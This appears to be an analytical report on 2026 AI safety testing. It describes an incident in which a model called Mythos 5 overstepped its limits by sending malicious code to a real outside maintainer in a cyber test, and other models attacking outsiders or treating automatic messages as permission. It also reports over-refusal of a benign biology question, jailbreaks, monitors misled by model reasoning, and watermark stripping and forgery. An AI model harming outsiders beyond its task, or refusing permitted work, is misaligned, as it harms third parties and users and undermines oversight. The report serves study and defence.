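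A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary, a process called compaction. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let Mythos 5 continue, while another AI system simulated the outside world's replies, or asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer.

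With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead, it went on with the attack or prepared for it in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Such an instruction would normally be in the prompt, where it might have more effect.

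Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

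They also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project called CLAUDE.md. Programmers often use such a file to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, so its presence does not show that the maintainer was simulated. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which is circular. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake.

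The researchers think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons, so a lack of ability does not explain the result. All the invalid reasons supported the same conclusion, that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was a real person, so arguments for that conclusion were more likely to be sound. The attacks continued despite 16 corrections, which is harder to explain as an honest mistake.

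Much of the evidence comes from what the models wrote about themselves, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour. The researchers suspect that training may have rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to check this.

Anthropic published its own analysis the same day, 23 October. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the company considered the behaviour severe. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already attributed this incident and the company's own to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in safety documents before July.

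In Anthropic's own incidents, the models' behaviour was more excusable. The prompt said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected them to the real internet.

### Why newer models behave better

To find out whether the July attack was an isolated event, AISI also created 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent is stuck on a cyber challenge after many failed attempts and could attack an outsider instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

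| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
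| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mainly stopped because an attack would have been wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A more capable model that stopped for the same reasons as GPT-5.5 might have gone further. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

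Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because training improved or because newer models are better at recognising a test.

AISI says it cannot tell. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. In the records of the recreated July attack, the researchers found that such suspicions generally led a model not to attack. The reasons in the table do not settle the matter, because a model that suspected a test might also write that an attack was out of scope. Training may well have helped, but these results are too weak to justify giving a newer model open internet access.

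By contrast, the rate rose across OpenAI's models. In AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra, which used an earlier set of runs, it was 0% for GPT-5.5, 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29% for Astra. OpenAI's cyber filters, which were off, would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

In the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked for permission before acting in 82% of runs. Each time, it received the same automatic message to continue and use its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automatic. The message is a standard setting in Inspect, AISI's testing software, so testers could fix this part of the problem by having the software refuse permission instead.

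### The new controls and their cost in realism

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, and staff must justify it each time. When AISI published the incident report, it was also building finer network controls and live monitoring for the ranges, and adding checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

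The July attack shows why limiting an agent to a list of approved sites may not be enough. Agents may need to download tools from GitHub, but a site that offers downloads may also let them open an account and contact a stranger. Network controls therefore have to allow downloads while blocking posts, messages and new accounts.

Live monitoring can flag or block a forbidden action as it happens. But a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning may wrongly treat the action as justified, just as the model did. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which checks records afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. Monitoring the agent's actions seems safer. If an agent opens an account on a real website during a test, the monitor should stop it regardless of the reason it gives.

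The safest option is to run tests offline. Testers can install tools in advance and keep copies of useful websites inside the range. Being offline also prevents the agent from looking up the answers. But real attackers use the internet, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because a scenario without it may not show what an attacker could do with the model. An offline range could therefore make a model look less capable than it is. It also makes comparisons over time harder, since a lower score might be due to the missing internet rather than a weaker model.

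Testers can also simulate the internet, as AISI did in its September and October studies, where another AI model wrote the response to every command. This cannot harm outsiders, but the tested model may notice the simulation. In 89% of its runs in the October study, GPT-6 Astra stated that the responses were fabricated, even though AISI had given the simulator extra tools and let it correct its mistakes. Astra found some real errors, but it also reported others that did not exist. In one case it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted only 63 characters.

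This makes Astra's high attack rate hard to interpret, because a model that thinks nothing is real may attack more readily than it would on the real internet. AISI replies that Astra was breaking the rules of its task either way, and that it sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real work for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in July. AISI therefore recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

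## How guardrails against misuse are built and tested

AISI's agents ran without the developers' cyber filters in July 2026, but the public gets models with several layers of guardrails. A harmful request that gets past one layer may still fail at the next. Developers build and run all the layers. Institutes test them and suggest improvements, but the developer decides what to change.

### A harmful request and the layers it meets

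Suppose someone with no scientific training wants to grow a dangerous virus and turns to a chatbot for help.

The first obstacle to misuse may be getting an account. A developer can check users' identities or offer its most capable models only to vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This keeps out many anonymous users and makes a ban harder to evade, but honest users lose some privacy, and a student or independent researcher may not qualify. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, prefers a graded approach. Its BioTIER benchmark, described in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), has 542 prompts in three tiers: extremely dangerous topics that developers should restrict, risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone.

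Restricting access to a tool also works only if outsiders cannot make their own copy. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate a biological tool from limited public information.

When a would-be attacker with an account sends a request, a classifier checks it and can block it before the model answers. If the request passes, the model may still refuse it, as the developer has trained it to do with such requests. If the model answers, a second classifier checks the request and answer together and can stop the answer from reaching the user.

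Refusal training covers many subjects, but its results are inconsistent. SecureBio found that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Classifiers can be stricter, but some cover only one kind of misuse, so a classifier for biological weapons may not catch requests for malware.

Because harmful requests are so rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. A service might receive 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would stop 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

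A would-be attacker may also split a project into many questions that each look harmless. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can miss the pattern, but account monitoring can detect it. The developer can then suspend the account, ban the user or, in serious cases, report them to the police. Monitoring requires the developer to keep records of conversations and sometimes have staff read them. A virologist's ordinary work may also look suspicious.

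Finally, the model may lack the information to answer because the developer removed dangerous material from its training data. This protection works even when the other layers fail, unless the user can supply the missing information. It also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers and others who need the same knowledge for good purposes.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 review, covers training, blocking and monitoring. It also covers testing before release, which helps developers decide which guardrails a model needs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a combination of the same three measures.

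Guardrails can seriously hinder honest users. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a question about a laboratory method for analysing patients' samples. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered. A molecular biologist gave the top mark, 85%, to answers from two of the open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One question isn't enough to show how often this happens, but strict guardrails on closed models could drive honest scientists to models with weaker guardrails.

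SecureBio found that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of BioTIER's benign prompts in early October 2026 and about 57% in early November. Some of these prompts are close to the boundary between benign and harmful requests, so a developer may have blocked them deliberately. Most of the other models SecureBio tracked barely changed. The jump means that a test done at launch can soon be out of date, even if the product's name stays the same.

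A layer can also fail because it isn't switched on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A test of the public product would not have found this gap.

### From a list of guardrails to a safety case

In February 2025, AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out a five-step method for judging guardrails. The developer states what the guardrails must achieve, lists the guardrails, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or review it, and supplies a template for developers to fill in.

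In May 2025, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of whom worked at AISI, applied these steps to an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse: one based on the model's inability to help with the harm and, once the model can help, one based on its guardrails.

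The hypothetical developer starts with a testable requirement that the assistant must not raise the expected yearly harm from novices above a set threshold. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it takes more than two weeks. The safety case therefore does not cover a well-funded state laboratory.

The developer then lists its guardrails, which include the layers described above. To keep those layers effective, it pays people who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it updates the model and classifiers to resist the jailbreaks it has learned about.

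Next, a red team, whose members play the attacker, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. The main result is a curve for each team member showing how many requests they got answered for the time they spent evading the guardrails.

Bans would disrupt this measurement because the team would spend its time opening new accounts. The testers therefore tell members when they would have lost an account, instead of banning them, and add a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

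The red team also needs a reason to try hard. The imaginary developer hires people with a record of defeating guardrails, pays them well for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. If they are better at defeating guardrails than the novices and have at least the same resources, the test should overstate how easily a novice would succeed.

### Why 300 failed attacks prove less than they seem to

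It may seem simpler to count successful attacks. Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this bound, which is one-sided. The two-sided Wilson interval used for the cyber tests would have a slightly higher upper limit, about 1.3%.

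Even an upper bound of 1% is not very reassuring. If the true rate were 1%, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

A more serious problem is that attackers learn from failure. They drop what does not work and build on what gets them closer, so their chance of success can jump from nearly zero to nearly 100% when they find a weakness. In one AISI test, an expert needed over seven hours to develop a universal jailbreak. AISI does not give the number of attempts, but if the expert had tried one prompt a minute and stopped after seven hours, the test would have recorded 420 failures. A tester would then have calculated an upper bound of 0.7% on the chance of success, even though the expert was close to an attack that worked on a wide range of harmful requests.

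Attackers also learn from one another, so a published jailbreak raises every attacker's chance of success at once. The tester's choice of attacks matters too, since 300 versions of the same weak attack show little about how a guardrail would handle a different one. In November 2026 AISI published a case study of how the choice of attacks can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

Measuring effort avoids some of these problems because attackers can learn during the test. But the red team eventually has to stop, and the curve beyond that point is an extrapolation.

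### From effort to remaining risk

To judge whether the effort is enough, Clymer and colleagues estimate how much it would reduce harm. In simplified form:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

People's chance of succeeding at misuse depends on how long they are willing to work, and evading guardrails uses up some of that time. If a novice with an unguarded assistant has a certain chance of success after t days, a novice with a guarded one has the same chance after t days plus the time needed to evade the guardrails. The developer calculates the expected harm with the guarded assistant, subtracts the harm that would have occurred without any assistant, and compares the difference with its threshold.

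In a hypothetical example, 50 novices a year each spend 60 days on a dangerous project. Without AI, 0.5% succeed. With an unguarded assistant, 3% succeed after 60 days and 1% after 30. The red team finds that evading the guardrails takes up half of the novices' time, so 60 days with the guarded assistant are equivalent to 30 days with the unguarded one, and 1% succeed.

| Situation | Chance per attempt | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
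| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 0.5% | 0.25 | – |
| Unguarded assistant | 3% | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Guarded assistant | 1% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The guardrails remove four-fifths of the added risk. If the developer's threshold is 0.4 added successes a year, the assistant passes when 50 novices try each year. If 100 try, it adds 0.5 successes and fails, although the guardrails are just as strong. Nobody knows the number of attempts precisely. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that very cautious assumptions could raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

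The calculation also treats each novice's project as independent, so it doesn't account for a jailbreak that everyone can suddenly use. To cover that case, the hypothetical developer keeps testing after release. Its red team can spend months on an attack and searches the internet, including black markets, for new jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the guardrails or restrict access.

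Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of all the guardrails. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a one-month response was fast enough. The risk rose slowly because novices need a long time to finish the project. A month is too long if an attacker needs only a few answers and can cause harm within days, so the method suits a slow biological project much better than many cyber-attacks. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

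### How hard experts have found it to defeat guardrails

By December 2025, when the Trends Report came out, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without guardrails.

AISI compared the guardrails of two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's guardrails in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second system required more than seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

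These are only two systems, tested on one of the most heavily defended subjects. Basic jailbreaks worked even on some recent models, and guardrails were often much weaker outside biology. Some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the strength of guardrails depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into them.

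In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs to find one become a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength, and testers also need to report computing costs and the number of requests. An automated search may send enough requests for account monitoring to detect it, so tests should include that monitoring.

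That spring, AISI reported a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden cyber content for every request tested, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Anthropic said that testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 before its June launch, although Amazon's researchers later found a narrower way around its guardrails. The best guardrails have probably become much harder to defeat completely, but partial failures remain common.

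SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows why it helps to test the layers separately. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions, including one with the biological classifiers switched off. SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. With the classifiers off, the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version on 6 November, which refused every request in that test. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

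Versions with all the guardrails had refused these requests throughout, so a test of the complete product would have missed the fault. That would have left only the classifiers to guard against this kind of request. The fix is good evidence that testing before release works, though the evidence covers only one task.

The institutes also find weaknesses and get developers to repair them. In September 2025 AISI published an account of its voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. The work with Anthropic led to the patch and guardrail redesign described earlier. In May 2026 AISI announced an agreement with Microsoft that also covers guardrail testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but that figure doesn't show how serious they were or how many the developers fixed.

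### Reporting flaws in guardrails

Institutes and invited testers find only some of the flaws. Independent researchers and ordinary users find others, and they need somewhere to report them.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the details. Many companies pay a reward, or bounty, for such reports. In AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, published in September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined how far this approach could work for AI guardrails. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they thought new bounty programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic could help. According to Professional Security, they also suggested principles for running such programmes, drawing partly on AISI's experience judging a public competition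 to attack AI agents.

A software company can often correct the faulty code, but a guardrail that blocks one version of a jailbreak may miss a slightly different one. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so *Policy Pulse* argues that universal jailbreaks need coordination between companies. Jailbreak reports can also be risky to send or store because they may have to include the dangerous answer that the researcher obtained.

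*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Most of these companies do not build frontier models, so the figures may be worse than those for the leading developers. But *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) said that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks in frontier models. It also said that companies can usually fix a problem once they know about it, so a missing channel leaves users exposed to flaws that someone has already found.

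A bounty can also help to measure risk. The hypothetical developer in the safety case buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls below what a novice could afford. A falling price would be a sign that the guardrails were becoming easier to defeat.

### Open-weight models

Most of these layers stop working once anyone can download a model's weights. Users can cheaply undo even refusal training by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples).

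Removing dangerous material before training is more promising than adding defences afterwards, because fine-tuning then has no hidden knowledge to unlock, and the user has to teach the model the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models. AISI, which took part, reported that filtering could be over ten times more effective than defences added after training at resisting harmful fine-tuning. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

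In October 2026 AISI published a study of pretraining data filtering in protein models, which are AI models that learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein, but someone could also misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason it was safe to release a model's weights.

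*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on a full set of protein data with models trained on sets without viral proteins. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins. The models were based on an existing design, ESM-2, and ranged from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The researchers tested how well the models predicted hidden parts of a protein, the effects of mutations, and which parts of a folded protein touch.

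Filtering mostly worked as intended. In the largest models, it clearly reduced performance on viral proteins and barely changed it on other proteins. The researchers also measured how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, both versions improved by about 0.23.

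The averages hide large differences between viruses. The unfiltered models did best on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and most of the loss came from that family. Filtering barely changed the predictions about mutations in influenza's family. A developer that reported only the average could therefore give a false impression of protection against a particular virus.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. The table shows how much computing the filtered models needed to match the unfiltered ones at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins. One exaFLOP is 10^18 calculations. The dollar figures use the study's assumptions about computing prices and efficiency.

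| Model size | Computing needed, in exaFLOPs | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $13–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If it rose in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one here would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, well within the $30,000 budget of the novice in the safety case. This extrapolation is rough, and the cost rose much faster than size between the two middle sizes in the table. But Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filtering in the 6.9-billion-weight language model from *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

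Besides computing power, an attacker needs the skill to fine-tune a model and the missing data. Protein data are mostly public, so this protection is weaker than it would be for secret or scattered information. Attacks that the study did not test may also require fewer resources.

The researchers trained only one model of each kind. They also stopped training earlier than the original ESM-2 developers did, and longer training would probably have made filtering more effective. They measured what the models could predict about viruses, which is very different from measuring whether anyone could cause an outbreak.

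Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust guardrail on its own and that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary. They found some support for controlling data in models with 650 million weights. Removing one group of viruses from the training data mainly affected predictions about that group, so what the models had learned from other viruses did not easily make up for the missing data. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, also question how much developers can rely on filtering in open models such as Evo 2, which was trained on DNA.

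Guardrails on closed models can still give governments and companies time to prepare. AISI calls the period between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its widespread availability an "adaptation buffer". For cyber abilities, open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so the buffer may be short.

### Whether the advice becomes a standard

On 12 October 2026 the British institute, AISI, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable models securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI thinks rapid progress has outpaced several practices companies use to manage risk, especially because risks now appear while a model is still being developed. Guardrails around the finished product come too late for those risks, so AISI asks developers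 to work with it on new technical practices and controls that also cover development.

It aims to establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, not to impose requirements. Developers would first have to try the practices, and a standards body would have to agree on a text. Agreement on guardrails seems some way off, since the International Network left them out of its first best-practice guide.

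The American approach is also voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. If both governments ask for similar practices, developers may treat them as the norm without a law, particularly if large customers start to ask for evidence of compliance. But a company that gains by ignoring the norm would still be free to do so.

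*Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The committee says Britain lacks, among other things, independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and powers to restrict or halt a model. It recommends new legislation and wants stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. It also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public body and a company disagree about safety.

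## Tracing content back to the model that made it

Guardrails don't stop every misuse, partly because many harmful uses of AI start with an innocent-looking request. Someone who asks a model for a picture of a fire at a power station may want to illustrate a novel or start a panic. If the picture spreads as news, the authorities will want to know whether it is genuine and, if it isn't, which model made it and who used that model.

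Four methods can help. The table uses "provider" for the company that offers an AI system under its own name.

| Method | Who has to cooperate | What a match shows | Usual failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed metadata | The provider and everyone who passes the file on | The provider signed a statement about this exact file | Someone removes it, often by accident |
| Watermark | The provider, which also has to offer a detector | The content probably passed through the provider's model | The text is too short, or someone rewrites it |
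| Stored record or fingerprint | The provider, which has to keep its outputs and search them | The model produced the same or very similar content | The provider kept no record |
| Detector that uses no mark | Nobody | The content resembles known AI output | It flags human work |

A missing mark proves very little about a picture's origin, because the picture may come from a camera, from a model that adds no marks, or from a marked file whose mark someone has removed.

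### Signed metadata

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its visible content, such as the date of a photograph. The main standard for signing it is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use it, and so does Anthropic for images and other files that Claude produces. It works in four steps:

1. The image generator writes a short statement about the finished picture, such as the name of the tool and the time.
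2. It adds a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture.
3. It signs the statement with a private key. A certificate links the key to the provider.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and decides whether to trust the certificate.

If everything matches, the file has not changed since the provider signed it. A forger would need the provider's private key, so a valid signature is the strongest evidence any of the four methods can offer. It proves who made the statement, but the statement could still be false. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user found a way to make the camera sign an image from elsewhere.

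Signed metadata is also easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many platforms strip it when they compress an upload. Text pasted into an email cannot carry it.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot or a copy and paste. In a picture, software can spread the signal over thousands of tiny changes in colour. Text can't hide changes like these, so a text watermark puts the signal in the choice of words.

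A language model writes one token at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of weather that is "cold and" either "overcast" or "grey". Researchers published a simple way to use such choices in 2023:

1. Before each token, the software combines a secret key with the preceding text and uses the result to mark part of the vocabulary as "green". The selection looks random and changes from token to token.
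2. The software makes the green tokens slightly more likely, and the model then chooses as usual.
3. A detector with the same key later recreates each selection and counts the green tokens.

Suppose that the green part is a share g of the vocabulary and that the text has T tokens. A writer who doesn't know the key will use about gT green tokens by chance. If the detector counts G green tokens, it calculates:

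z = (G − gT) ÷ √(T g (1 − g))

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. So z is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the count expected by chance.

In a text of 200 tokens with g = 0.5, chance alone would make about 100 tokens green, give or take 7. If the detector counts 128, z is 28 ÷ 7.07, or about 3.96. Unmarked text scores that high about 4 times in 100,000. Such a score is strong evidence of a watermark in a single memo that investigators already suspect, but a platform that ran the same test on ten million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 370 of them.

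If someone rewrites half the text, the untouched half still has about 64 green tokens, and the rewritten half has about 50 by chance. G falls to about 114 and z to about 2, a z-score that roughly 1 in 40 unmarked texts would reach. A detector that set its threshold there would wrongly flag about 240,000 of the ten million posts.

A longer text makes up for some of the loss. If the proportion of green tokens stays the same, z grows with the square root of the length, so 800 tokens of the half-rewritten text would bring z back to 3.96. The formula assumes that tokens are independent. Repeated phrases break this assumption, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated sequence only once.

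### How SynthID differs

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses tokens through a knockout tournament instead of using a green list. The model draws several candidate tokens according to its ordinary probabilities, and each gets a random-looking score based on a key and the preceding words. The higher score wins each match, and the final winner goes into the text. The detector recalculates the scores and checks whether they are higher than expected by chance. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* reports that Google has used SynthID-Text on text from its Gemini models since 2024 and that Claude's watermark is a version of it.

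A tournament with one round shows how this leaves a trace. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, each scores 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the model draws two candidates. Half the time it draws the same word twice, and the winner has a 50% chance of scoring 1. The other half, it draws both words, and the winner has a 75% chance of scoring 1 because it scores 0 only if both words do. Overall, 62.5% of the chosen words score 1, compared with 50% in unmarked text. Across many sentences, each word still appears half the time. The real system uses many rounds, which give the detector more scores to examine.

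If the model is certain of the next word, all the candidates are the same and the tournament has no effect. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, in which only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker watermark than essays.

A green list with a strong push can make text worse, because it makes some words more common than the model would. Critics argue that any influence on word choice must make text worse, but the basic form of SynthID-Text avoids this shift in word frequency on average, as the example shows. Google DeepMind also found no significant difference between user ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports a reply from Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, that quality suffers only in very short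 texts, which the code exempts.

### What a watermark proves

A match shows that Claude probably helped produce the text, but investigators cannot tell from it whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited a person's draft. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers could put an AI signature on their own press releases by asking Claude to clean up or translate them. The warning is right about translation, because Claude chooses every word of the translated text. A light proofread changes so few words that a detector may find nothing. Treating a match as proof of machine authorship would therefore be unfair to people who wrote a text themselves and used Claude to translate it.

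Each provider also has its own key, so Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from Gemini. A negative result therefore does not show that a person wrote the text, and an investigator with a forged memo may have to ask one provider after another to check it.

The signal is also easy to weaken. Anthropic expects some of the watermark to survive light editing but admits that a complete rewrite removes it. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) tested a green-list watermark on text that people had paraphrased. The detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise the watermark with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. An article can be that long, but most social media posts are too short.

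SynthID-Text has similar weaknesses. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, found that paraphrasing the text, mixing it with other text, or translating it into another language and back made the watermark much harder to detect while keeping the meaning. A determined forger can automate each of these changes.

Image watermarks survive ordinary compression better, but a targeted attack can still defeat them. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that needs neither the key nor access to the detector. The attack cut the detection rate of the most resistant scheme tested to 43%.

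Forged watermarks may be a worse problem for investigators than removed ones. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev queried models with green-list watermarks many times and learned enough of the pattern to imitate it. For under $50, they could add a convincing watermark to other text or remove a real one, with an average success rate above 80%. Someone could use this attack to make a document look like the output of a particular company's model. A watermark is therefore a good reason to ask the company for its records during a crisis, but it is too weak to support a public accusation on its own.

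### Records and fingerprints of outputs

A provider can also check a suspicious text or picture against what its model has produced. It stores each output, or a fingerprint of it, and searches the collection when someone submits a sample. A hash finds only exact copies, but a perceptual fingerprint describes the main features of a picture or recording and can still match after someone crops or compresses the file. For text, the provider can search for passages with a similar meaning.

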